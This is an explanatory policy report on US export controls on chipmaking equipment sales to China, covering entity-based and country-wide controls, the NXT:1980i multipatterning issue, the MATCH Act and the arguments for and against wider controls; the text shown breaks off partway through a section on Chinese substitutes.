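# Country-wide controls on chipmaking equipment sales to China

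## How sales of chipmaking tools to China are controlled now

Chipmaking tools, which official texts call semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), are the machines and components used to make computer chips. The United States limits their sale to China because advanced chips run artificial intelligence (AI) systems and modern weapons, and because China depends on foreign suppliers for the best of these machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It requires a licence to sell some tools to any buyer in China, and usually refuses it. For many other tools, it requires a licence only if the buyer is an organisation it has named or a factory that makes advanced chips. Some members of Congress and policy analysts want country-wide controls on many of those tools too, and the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in early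 December 2026, would impose some.

### The tools and their makers

A chip factory, or fab, moves a thin silicon disc called a wafer through hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines. Lithography machines shine light through a mask to print a circuit pattern on a light-sensitive coating. Etching machines cut that pattern into the material underneath, deposition machines add thin films of material, and inspection machines look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below. These steps repeat until the circuit is complete. Tools account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Machines start at around $5–10 million each, but an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns, can cost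 nearly $400 million. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines.

ASML and four other firms, referred to here as the toolmakers, hold an estimated 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. The figure comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan congressional committee on competition with China's ruling Communist Party. ASML has about 83% of the lithography market; its rivals Canon and Nikon mainly sell machines for making older kinds of chip. Three of the toolmakers are American. Lam Research specialises in etching, deposition and cleaning, KLA specialises in inspection and measurement, and Applied Materials sells in most segments except lithography. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with Lam and Applied, and also makes the machines that coat wafers and develop the printed pattern.

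Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, mostly outside lithography. Immersion DUV machines, the generation just behind EUV, print with deep-ultraviolet light through a layer of water. The committee wrote that China had not yet produced a commercially viable one, but in July 2026 the state newspaper China Daily relayed a report that a Chinese company had begun producing them (*US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough*).

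The industry sorts chips by "node", a label for a manufacturing generation. It is given in nanometres (nm) but no longer measures any particular part of the chip. A smaller node means more transistors in the same area. The committee classes logic chips, which do the calculating, as advanced at 16/14 nm and below, foundational above that and up to 40 nm, and legacy above 40 nm. For memory chips, it counts NAND flash with 128 or more layers and DRAM at roughly 18 nm or below as advanced.

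AI processors need advanced logic because a smaller node gives the same computing output with less power and space. They also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked DRAM. A country that cannot buy the tools to make either must buy the finished chips or make worse ones in smaller numbers. IAPS expects Chinese fabs to make only 1–2% as many AI chips as US companies in 2026, and attributes much of the gap to the tool controls. The figure alone does not show how much of the gap comes from the controls and how much from other constraints on Chinese fabs.

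### Two layers of control

The country-wide controls cover more than three dozen types of tool that fabs use only for advanced chips. BIS kept the list narrow to avoid restricting the production of older chips. The same licence requirement applies whether the Chinese buyer is a carmaker's chip supplier or a military laboratory.

The other layer of controls depends on the buyer. Exports to organisations on BIS's Entity List need a licence, and this requirement can cover every item under US jurisdiction, including ordinary spare parts. BIS also has an end-use control that applies to any fab in China that makes advanced chips, whether or not it is on the list. The House Select Committee on the CCP names CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, as the main example of a firm that reaches the advanced thresholds but is not on the Entity List. Americans also need a licence to support advanced fabs, including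 to service machines already installed.

For a tool that ships from the United States, the two layers combine like this:

| Buyer in China | Tool used only for advanced chips | Tool used for both advanced and older chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fab on the Entity List | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Unlisted fab that makes advanced chips | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Unlisted fab that makes only older chips | Licence needed | No licence needed |

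Almost all of the policy dispute is about the bottom right-hand cell. Many etching, deposition and inspection machines are node-agnostic, meaning they work as well on a 7 nm chip as on a 28 nm one. A seller therefore has to know what happens inside the customer's building, including after delivery. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, but it warns sellers to be suspicious if a bridge or passage lets wafers travel from an older fab to an advanced one next door. It also warns about older fabs that order tools designed for advanced chips, and about new customers that share senior engineers with a listed firm.

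BIS sometimes grants licences for sales to buyers on the Entity List, so listing is not a ban. One listed fab can also buy equipment for older chips under an exception, provided the seller notifies BIS 45 days ahead and confirms every year that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced chips.

### From SMIC's listing to the Hua Hong letters

The first big restriction came in 2019, when the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block EUV sales to China. In December 2020 BIS put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the Entity List, but its licensing policy was permissive, and it kept approving sales of tools to the company.

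In October 2022, BIS moved from controls on single companies to controls on whole categories of tool. Its new rule covered specified tools essential to making advanced chips and restricted how Americans could help Chinese fabs make those chips. In October 2023, BIS added more tools and extended the controls beyond China to Macau and the other destinations under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued in December, added further tools, controlled high-bandwidth memory and widened US jurisdiction over machines built abroad. A companion rule put more Chinese fabs and toolmakers on the Entity List.

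The December 2024 rule also shows how quickly a technical threshold can become outdated. BIS had defined advanced DRAM by half-pitch, a measure of the spacing between lines on the chip. Memory makers could stay outside that definition by redesigning or stacking the memory cells, which let them fit far more data on a chip without reducing the spacing. BIS replaced the half-pitch threshold with limits on the area of a memory cell and on the amount of memory per square millimetre.

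That rule still appears to be the last major change to the tool controls. BIS amended and clarified it in January 2025. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, records no new tool rule between then and June 2026, and no additions to the Entity List in the first half of 2026. BIS did act on particular buyers in 2025. In September it penalised several Chinese companies that it believed had helped SMIC get restricted tools, as Transport Topics reported in *US Tightens Export Controls on Chinese Subsidiaries*. The same month it issued the Affiliates Rule, which would extend a listing to subsidiaries that are at least half-owned, but it has since suspended that rule until 10 January 2027. BIS's next large semiconductor rule, in November 2026, covered AI chips, foreign data centres and the checks that foundries must make on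 chip designers. Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no changes to the tool controls.

BIS can also send companies private "is-informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on the recipients without BIS having to make a rule. In April 2026 the Commerce Department told at least a handful of suppliers to stop sending certain tools and materials to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to two people who spoke to Karen Freifeld of Reuters. Lam, Applied and KLA were believed to be among the recipients. These three toolmakers received similar letters in 2022 about advanced fabs in China, and those restrictions later became general rules. Under the current administration, such letters have not always led to general rules.

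*Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) notes that neither Hua Hong nor its subsidiary Huali was under US trade sanctions at the time. It was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that supports tighter controls. Huali's website lists one of the two plants, Fab 6 in Shanghai, as a 28/22 nm fab. Reuters had reported in March that Huali was developing a 7 nm process there, with help from a toolmaker backed by the Chinese technology company Huawei, and planned to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The other plant was apparently still under construction. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the letters but told Freifeld that they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the US toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

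### How a 28 nm machine makes 7 nm chips

A fab can go from 28 nm to 7 nm without replacing its lithography machines. ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion DUV machine, is the standard example. The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. The NXT:1980i uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, is 1.35. The factor k₁ reflects everything engineers can do to sharpen the image, and it cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. These values give a minimum half-pitch of about 36 nm. ASML rates the machine at 38 nm, or lines 76 nm apart. The closest wires on a typical 28 nm chip are about 90 nm apart, so one exposure is enough.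 On a 7 nm chip they are about 40 nm apart, which is too close for one exposure to print them clearly.

One way around this is to print the pattern in stages. The fab first prints every second line, 80 nm apart, and etches those lines into a hard layer on the wafer. It then coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern by 40 nm, and prints and etches the remaining lines in the gaps. Another method needs only one exposure to make the lines. The fab prints a row of temporary ridges, deposits a thin film over them, and etches the film away except on the two sides of each ridge. It then removes the ridges, which leaves two lines in place of each one. Repeating the process gives four lines per ridge, so ridges printed 120 nm apart can produce lines 30 nm apart. The fab then uses further exposures to trim the lines into a circuit.

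The extra exposures take machine time. The original version of the NXT:1980i handles at most about 275 wafers an hour, so it completes fewer than 140 an hour when a layer needs two exposures and fewer than 70 when it needs four. The fab also needs more etching, deposition and inspection equipment for the same output. Yield, the share of chips that work, tends to fall as well, because each pass can introduce a stray particle or a misplaced line. As a hypothetical example, if 99.5% of chips survived each pass, 90% would still be good after 20 passes and only 74% after 60.

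Immersion DUV machines can make advanced chips, though. Taiwan's TSMC used them to make its first 7 nm chips, before it brought in EUV. SMIC was making chips at least as advanced as 7 nm for Huawei by 2023, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. In *Lithography War* (2026), the pseudonymous lithography writer @lithos_graphein attributes China's continued output of advanced chips to the Western lithography tools that its fabs could still buy.

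BIS separates immersion machines by their overlay, the error in placing one pattern on top of another, which matters most when a fab prints a single layer in several steps. The country-wide control covers machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less. ASML's NXT:1980i has an overlay of 1.6 nm, so it falls just outside the control. US rules therefore aim to keep it only from fabs that make advanced chips and from organisations whose Entity List entry carries "footnote 5", a label BIS created in December 2024 for those it links to China's advanced-chip effort. A Chinese fab that makes 28 nm chips and is not on the list is in neither group. ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024. Because the machine is Dutch, there is also a question of how US law applies to it.

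### Foreign machines under US law

The United States claims control over some goods made entirely abroad, under its foreign direct product rule. For example, a South Korean company might build an etching machine in South Korea. Like any modern machine, it contains chips, and one might be a controller from a fab in Taiwan. If that fab used an American tool to make the controller, the controller is a product of US technology. Because the etching machine contains the controller, it comes under US rules if BIS has specified both that type of machine and its destination or buyer. The South Korean company then needs an American licence.

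In December 2024, BIS wrote two rules for foreign-made chipmaking tools that depend on US technology, after finding that the Chinese firms it was worried about were still buying them. One covers tools on the country-wide list going to any buyer in China. The other covers a wider range of tools, but only when a footnote 5 organisation is a party to the deal. American tools are so common in the world's fabs that BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip inside a machine was made with them. Even one chip is therefore a warning sign that exporters must resolve before shipping.

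BIS enforces this principle. In June 2026 it fined the German company Bosch about $36 million under an older version of the rule, because two subsidiaries had made sensors and automotive software in German plants that relied on US-technology equipment, knowing that the products were for Huawei or its affiliates. An American tool also remains controlled if the last stage of its production moves abroad. According to Miller & Chevalier, Applied Materials shifted assembly and testing to South Korea after a customer was added to the Entity List. BIS still treated the tools as American, and in February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million.

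The December 2024 rules exempt 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. BIS says it exempted them because their governments belong to international export control regimes and have the legal power to control the important tools themselves. By then, the Netherlands and Japan had both adopted country-wide controls similar to the American ones, though their restrictions on particular buyers are looser. The exemption depends partly on where a shipment starts, so a Dutch company shipping from Malaysia, which is not exempt, still needs a US licence to send certain tools to a footnote 5 fab.

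The decision to export an NXT:1980i from the Netherlands therefore rests mainly with the Dutch government, even when the US government has singled out the buyer. The House Select Committee on the CCP regards this as a choice that the United States could reverse. It believes the existing rule can lawfully cover any foreign chipmaking tool, because all of them contain chips made with US technology.

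## The case for controls that cover all of China

A Chinese fab that is not on the Entity List and makes only older chips can buy node-agnostic tools without a licence. Supporters of country-wide controls argue that this undermines the other controls, because BIS cannot reliably tell which fabs will stay in that category. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control Strategy*, from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the result "whack-a-mole" because when BIS restricts one buyer, the buying continues through fronts.

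### Why advocates distrust lists

New fabs appear faster than BIS can list them. The usual examples are SwaySure, Shenzhen Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn, three chipmakers that members of Congress have linked to Huawei. BIS added them to the Entity List in December 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that all three were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers for 2022 to 2024. An investment company of the Shenzhen city government owns SwaySure and PST. It also owns Pengxinwei (PXW), a Huawei-linked fab that BIS listed in December 2022, two years before it listed PXW's sister companies.

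*Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), presented to a House subcommittee, lists Chinese chip companies that BIS had still not named. They include Huawei-affiliated fabs across the street from listed ones, and new SMIC fabs that the company presents as 28 nm plants but that McGuire believes are working on more advanced chips. Another is GTX Semiconductor, which McGuire says was created to get around the restrictions on its listed parent, the research centre ICRD. The list also included Huali, for its 7 nm work, five months before the Commerce Department sent its letters about the two Hua Hong plants. In a 2026 follow-up report, the House Select Committee on the CCP warned that by the time governments agree that a fab like Huali's is advanced, it may already have all the tools it needs.

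Once a machine is in China, US officials also have little chance to check who uses it. Eight House members from both parties made this point in a February 2026 letter to the secretaries of state and commerce, published by Rep. Gregory Meeks's office as *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter Pledging Bipartisan Support* (2026). Inspections need advance permission from the Chinese authorities and can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the inspectors. A fab can also change what a machine is used to make without moving it. According to a December 2025 Financial Times report that the committee cites, Chinese fabs had used second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML immersion machines enough to sustain 7 nm production.

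There is less public evidence that firms move machines from unlisted fabs to advanced ones. Dean Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told the same subcommittee that Chinese firms either stockpile NXT:1980i machines or divert them to advanced lines, but cited no specific case. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote only that China "could be diverting them". The concern is not purely theoretical, since BIS penalised companies in 2025 that it believed had helped SMIC get restricted tools.

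Advocates also doubt that BIS can work out which companies are linked. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that Chinese firms can cooperate without formal corporate links, because they must comply with the Communist Party or face retaliation. It describes Huawei as directing fabs that are independent on paper. It also points to CXMT and Changxin Jidian, two memory companies with the same ultimate owner. The committee classes only CXMT as restricted, and all five toolmakers sell to Changxin Jidian. Companies majority-owned by the Chinese state accounted for 69% of the toolmakers' China revenue in 2024. State ownership makes it harder for an exporter to treat each buyer as a separate business, though it does not prove that a fab passes its machines to other companies.

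A country-wide control avoids these judgements, because an exporter needs to know only whether a tool is going to China. IAPS finds that the most effective controls, above all the one on EUV lithography machines, have kept a tool out of China altogether, whereas Huawei has used networks of affiliates to get older immersion machines. Its primer does not recommend country-wide controls on more tools. EUV machines were also unusually easy to control, since only one company makes them and fabs need them only for advanced chips.

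### What the toolmakers' sales show

The most detailed evidence comes from the toolmakers. Over 11 months, the House Select Committee on the CCP collected data from all five for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It assumed the figures were accurate, converted euros and yen to dollars at fixed rates, and let each company respond to the findings about it. Much of the underlying data is not public. The companies' fiscal years end at different times, so the totals do not match any one calendar year.

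The toolmakers earned $38 billion in China in 2024, 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022. Some of them told the committee that this was partly because customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, so they filled Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. The total therefore shows how much China depends on foreign tools, but not how much of the buying was an attempt to get around controls.

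China's share of the immersion DUV machines that ASML sold, counted in units, rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. China's purchases also rose in absolute terms, from 15 to 20 machines a year in 2021 and 2022 to 90 in 2024, according to McGuire. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's more advanced immersion machines for all of China, which cut Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i to zero. Chinese buyers turned to the less advanced NXT:1980i, the best model that most Chinese fabs could still buy, and their purchases of it nearly tripled from 2023 to 2024.

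Sales figures do not show what the buyers made with these machines. Most of the machines may well have really been used for 28 nm production, but advocates argue that a small fraction would be enough to make a large number of AI chips. In the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres estimate that the 90 or so machines bought in 2024 could support several million wafers of 7 nm-class chips. They assume each machine can make up to 2.4 million exposures a year, which means running at 275 wafers an hour without stopping.

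As a rough estimate, 90 machines could process about 2.2 million wafers a year if each wafer needed 100 immersion exposures. Fedasiuk and Torres put Huawei's 2026 target at 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating in its AI processors. If a wafer produced only ten working dies, Huawei would need 160,000 wafers, or about 7% of that capacity. The true fraction would be higher, because real machines stop for maintenance and a fab also needs enough etching and deposition tools, but it could still be small enough for inspectors to miss.

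### The Lam Research example

The House Select Committee on the CCP checked Lam's sales for signs that new companies had taken over the buying when older ones were restricted. It counted a firm as restricted if the firm or a known affiliate was on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or the Treasury's investment list. It measured Lam's sales to firms that were restricted at the time of the sale, and separately its sales to firms that were restricted as of February 2025.

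| Share of Lam's China revenue | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms restricted at the time of sale | 29% | 7% |
| Firms restricted as of February 2025 | 39% | 59% |
| Difference: firms restricted only after the sale | 10% | 52% |

The last row is calculated by subtraction, assuming that no firm came off the lists in the meantime. By the committee's dollar figures, sales to these later-restricted firms rose from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion. More than half of Lam's China revenue in fiscal 2024 therefore came from firms that the US government later restricted.

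The committee infers that Lam "may have" moved sales from restricted customers to substitutes for them. It does not allege that Lam or any other toolmaker broke the law. It also does not break down Lam's revenue by customer, so the figures cannot show whether the new buyers were replacing restricted fabs or expanding for their own reasons. For example, four of the five toolmakers counted CXMT, which the Pentagon added to its list in January 2025, as a customer. If Lam was one of them, CXMT's purchases are part of the 52%, even though CXMT was already China's leading DRAM maker and not a stand-in for another company.

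The figures are better evidence of delay than of deliberate evasion. The US government restricted these Lam customers only after they had bought billions of dollars' worth of tools and services. Any list will involve some delay, because officials often cannot see what a fab makes until it has bought its equipment and started work. Tokyo Electron's figures moved in the same direction, though by much less.

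### Would stricter licences or better lists be enough?

Lists do affect the firms on them. The three US toolmakers' combined sales to firms that were already restricted fell by 56% from 2022 to 2024. If BIS listed firms sooner and refused more licences, it might close the gaps without extending controls to the whole country.

Its treatment of SMIC suggests that licensing is part of the problem. Under the permissive policy that came with the company's listing, BIS presumed denial only for tools "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and judged applications for all other tools case by case. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained licensing data for two toolmakers that wanted to supply SMIC or its affiliates:

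| Outcome of applications | First toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 56% of the first company's applications and 59% of the second's. The data does not show which tools these were or what they were worth. The committee thinks it very unlikely that the tools were specifically for advanced chips, but SMIC could have used node-agnostic tools on its advanced lines.

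Lenient licensing therefore helps to explain how SMIC kept buying equipment after it was listed. It cannot explain most of the sales to unlisted fabs making older chips, because those sales did not need a licence. A country-wide control would itself be a licence requirement, so it would achieve little if BIS kept approving more than half of the applications. Both the committee and McGuire want BIS to refuse applications by default.

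The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 was an attempt to fix the lists. It covers half-owned subsidiaries of listed companies, and the companies that those subsidiaries half-own in turn, so BIS would not have to find and name each one. This would deal with some of the unlisted subsidiaries that McGuire identified.

The rule would not have solved the problem in Shenzhen, where PXW was on the Entity List but its sister companies, SwaySure and PST, were not, because PXW did not own them. It would have covered them only if BIS had listed a company that owned at least half of each. It would also miss firms that work together without ownership ties. The House Select Committee on the CCP thought the rule might help BIS respond faster, but wanted it to cover every affiliate of a restricted Chinese fab, even where the listed firm owns less than half.

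The rule was in force for only about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. In return, China agreed to suspend the rare-earth export controls it had announced that October, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension Affiliates Rule Expansion*. BIS has since extended the suspension by two months, so the rule will return in January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again.

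Better lists are possible, but the US government has not kept to them when they conflicted with other goals. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had shelved several technology measures against China before a meeting between the two presidents. Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, two senior House Democrats, objected in a public letter. BIS could suspend a country-wide rule of its own just as easily, but a law such as the MATCH Act would be harder to trade away.

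Ball supports tighter controls but thinks the US system for American-made tools is sound. In Ball's view, the larger problem is that companies in allied countries can sell what American firms cannot. The Lam figures are evidence against the first part of that view, because Lam is an American company and the US system covered its sales to firms that were later restricted.

### How wide the controls could be

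Advocates agree on the principle of country-wide controls but differ on how many tools they should cover. The main proposals are:

| Tools covered across China | Main supporters | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines above set performance levels | American Enterprise Institute | Advanced chips, and older ones such as 28 nm that use the same machines |
| Node-agnostic tools that BIS already treats as chokepoints | House Select Committee on the CCP, McGuire | Advanced chips and many older ones |
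| All tools that can process 300 mm wafers | House Select Committee on the CCP, McGuire | Nearly all new production at about 90 nm and below |

The lithography proposal focuses on the step where China has the fewest alternatives. ASML supplies about 90% of immersion machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Fedasiuk and Torres propose that BIS set limits based on measurable features such as overlay and lens aperture, regardless of what the buyer intends to make. They accept that this would cost ASML revenue, cause friction with the Netherlands and probably lead China to retaliate. The MATCH Act has moved towards this narrower scope. An amendment removed its blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress Moves to Strip Commerce of Chip Export Discretion with the MATCH Act*.

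The next proposal would use two existing categories in the US export rules, 3B993 and 3B994. They cover less advanced immersion machines, including the NXT:1980i, along with many tools for etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. BIS wrote them for controls on particular fabs, so it has already decided which tools matter and could apply the same definitions to all of China.

The widest proposal would control tools according to the size of wafer they process. All advanced fabs use wafers 300 mm across, so the control would cover every complete tool on an advanced production line. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that toolmakers would find this threshold almost impossible to design around. Other thresholds have been easier to avoid, as BIS found with its original definition of advanced DRAM. The committee would allow licences only where a Chinese company already makes a comparable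 tool in substantial quantities. It would also control the two BIS categories, because the wafer rule would not cover every tool in them.

Most newer fabs for older chips also use 300 mm wafers, and the committee and McGuire want to limit those fabs too. McGuire cites a projection that China's share of the world's mature chips (28 nm and older) will rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% by 2027, and fears that Beijing could use this position to disrupt foreign supply chains. Limiting China's production of older chips is a different aim from keeping it out of advanced chipmaking. The evidence about unlisted fabs supports controls on tools that could end up in advanced production, but it does not show that the United States should also hold back older chips. Ball thinks that question is worth asking and leaves it to Congress.

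In their February 2026 letter, the eight House members proposed another test for country-wide controls, which would cover all equipment and components that China cannot make for itself. BIS would have to keep revising the list of controlled items as Chinese suppliers improved. The members included components because Chinese toolmakers can otherwise build their own machines from foreign parts, such as the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place during processing. Fedasiuk and Torres would start with complete lithography machines and control components later, since assembling such a machine from parts is much harder than buying one.

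A ban on new sales would also leave several hundred immersion machines running in China. Many advocates therefore want to stop foreign companies from servicing them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that ending ASML's regular maintenance would significantly degrade China's immersion fleet within a year (CNAS, 2025).

### A separate argument from AI governance

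Another argument for the controls applies whether or not the United States stays ahead of China. Governments may one day want to agree on limits to the development of dangerous AI systems, and they would need a way to check that other countries were complying. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could make such an agreement impossible. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI.

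Barnett considers a system in which governments ban AI training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. They would place large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory to make sure that none went elsewhere. Tracking new chips would be easier than finding those that companies had already sold. Inspectors would have few places to watch, because a small number of factories now make nearly all high-end AI chips and depend on a few suppliers for equipment such as EUV machines. Barnett expects monitoring to become much harder if production spreads, and thinks this would be hard to reverse.

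For chipmaking tools, this reasoning supports controls that keep China from building a large advanced chip industry outside the present supply chain. It gives little reason to restrict older chips, which are not used to train large AI models. Inspectors might also be able to monitor a small number of Chinese fabs if Beijing agreed to inspections. Without that agreement, tool controls could limit how many new AI chips China makes, but they could not be used to verify what it does with the chips it already has.

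## The case against, and whether wider controls would slow China

Opponents of wider controls mostly accept the ban on EUV machines, which China cannot yet replace. They object to country-wide controls on tools that China already makes or could soon make. They argue that these controls would give Chinese toolmakers customers they could not otherwise win, and would cost Western toolmakers revenue that pays for research. They also expect the controls to disrupt supplies of ordinary chips and provoke retaliation. Equipment suppliers opposed the first version of the MATCH Act, which had broader restrictions on immersion DUV and cryogenic etching machines, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*.

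### A protected market for Chinese toolmakers

Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, set out this argument in detail for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Applied Materials and another US toolmaker, Onto Innovation, funded the paper. The paper describes "design-out", in which Chinese fabs replace American tools with Chinese ones where they can, and otherwise with tools from countries such as Japan or South Korea. Fabs do this even for older chips that US rules do not restrict, because the rules might change. Some companies told CSIS that Chinese officials made fabs buy most of their equipment from a "white list" of domestic suppliers, even when those tools gave lower yields.

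A new toolmaker finds and fixes faults in its machines by running them in a working fab, but fabs are reluctant to risk their wafers on unproven machines. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) argues that the controls removed this obstacle. When memory makers YMTC and CXMT lost access to American tools, the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura took over much of the work and gained experience far faster than they otherwise would have. An industry insider quoted in the article calls this the "largest unforced technology transfer in history".

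Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, replies that China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before the controls. His *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024) cites a Chinese government roadmap from September 2015. The roadmap called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes by 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm processes by 2025, and to make immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it, and more than 800 people worked on the effort. China also came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells, which the United States never controlled.

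Allen separates China's wish to replace foreign tools from its ability to do so. The controls strengthened the wish, but they also took away critical components and expert advice that American companies could generally sell to Chinese toolmakers before October 2022. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly in the last two years of Allen's data. In 2023 Chinese firms still supplied only 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value, and between 9.6% and 15% of what fabs in China bought.

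More recent figures strengthen the opponents' case. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell (2026) report that Chinese tools had only 10–15% of the home market before the controls tightened, despite years of state support. The share then rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. They attribute the increase mainly to customers' fear of losing access to foreign tools, which led them to buy the domestic ones they had avoided.

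The 35% figure counts machines. By spending, Chinese tools made up only about 23% of purchases in 2025, according to Lee Hyung-doo (2026) of the South Korean newspaper ETNews. Foreign suppliers still sell most of the expensive machines. The research firm MIR counted only tools that process wafers and got 21%, up from 10% in 2021, according to a Nikkei article cited by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). These figures are closer to the House Select Committee on the CCP's estimate of 14% for 2023, and suggest fast growth from a low base. Shivakumar and colleagues say the 35% share beat China's 2015 target of 30%, but according to Allen, that target applied only to equipment for 20–14 nm processes.

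The controls were only one cause of this growth. Beijing reportedly requires fabs to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). Tools are also in short supply worldwide. Delivery times at leading foreign suppliers have reached 24 months (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge*), so some fabs may buy Chinese machines because they arrive sooner.

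Chinese fabs still spend more than three-quarters of their equipment budgets on foreign tools. China's equipment market was worth about $49 billion in 2025, so roughly $38 billion went to foreign suppliers. A broad ban would shift much of that money to Chinese toolmakers, to the extent that they could make what the fabs need. This is a concern even though Beijing is already committed to self-sufficiency, because many fabs evidently still prefer foreign machines when they can get them.

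### Would Western toolmakers have less money for research?

Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, according to Index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*. China provided more than 30% of each company's sales. It provided over 40% of Tokyo Electron's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Losing much of this revenue could force the companies to cut research, which would make it easier for Chinese rivals to catch up.

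So far the controls have not reduced the companies' total sales in China. Allen found that the three US toolmakers' revenue grew faster there than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). Much of this growth was probably stockpiling ahead of expected restrictions, so it is weak evidence of what would happen under a wider ban. Toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China would have grown much more if fabs had not been replacing American tools.

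Allen also replies that demand would move to fabs outside China. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told investors in July 2024 that the company plans around world demand for wafers and that it does not matter which country makes them. If Chinese fabs cannot make a chip the world wants, a fab elsewhere will need the tools to make it.

This reasoning works best for advanced chips. Companies outside China are wary of building fabs for older chips because they fear Chinese overcapacity. If Chinese fabs could keep making those chips with Chinese tools, Western toolmakers might never get the orders. In the short term, the shortage would reduce the loss, since a toolmaker with a two-year waiting list can sell a machine meant for China to the next customer.

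Some toolmakers are already losing Chinese revenue without new controls. Five large Japanese toolmakers sold 12% less in China in the year to March 2026, their first fall, although the Chinese market barely changed in size in 2025. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from a peak of 50% in 2024 to 27% in the first three months of 2026. But the decline is not general, since China imported a record amount of chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to the think tank Silverado (2026).

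Controls have also changed where American companies build their tools. In 2021 the three US firms sold $1.60 of equipment in China for every dollar of such equipment that the United States exported there. By 2024 they sold $3.10. Industry sources told Allen that companies originally moved production to avoid rules that covered only shipments from the United States. As a result, the United States lost manufacturing jobs and the tools still reached China.

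Reinsch and colleagues object most strongly to controls that the United States applies alone, because foreign competitors can take the sales. They cite a New York Federal Reserve study in which non-US suppliers earned higher revenues and profits after Washington put their Chinese customers on an export control list. Allen supports tighter controls but thinks half measures bring most of the drawbacks and few of the benefits. Joint controls would address the objection about Japanese and Dutch competitors, but they would not stop Chinese toolmakers from gaining customers.

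### Which machines can China replace?

The effect of banning sales of a tool depends on whether a Chinese company makes a comparable one. If one does, a Chinese fab can buy that tool instead. Production may suffer while engineers adjust the process and the Chinese supplier expands, but the main long-term effect is that the foreign supplier loses the sale to the Chinese one. If there is no substitute, the fab cannot carry out the step that the banned tool performs, and its other machines are of little use for making chips that need that step.

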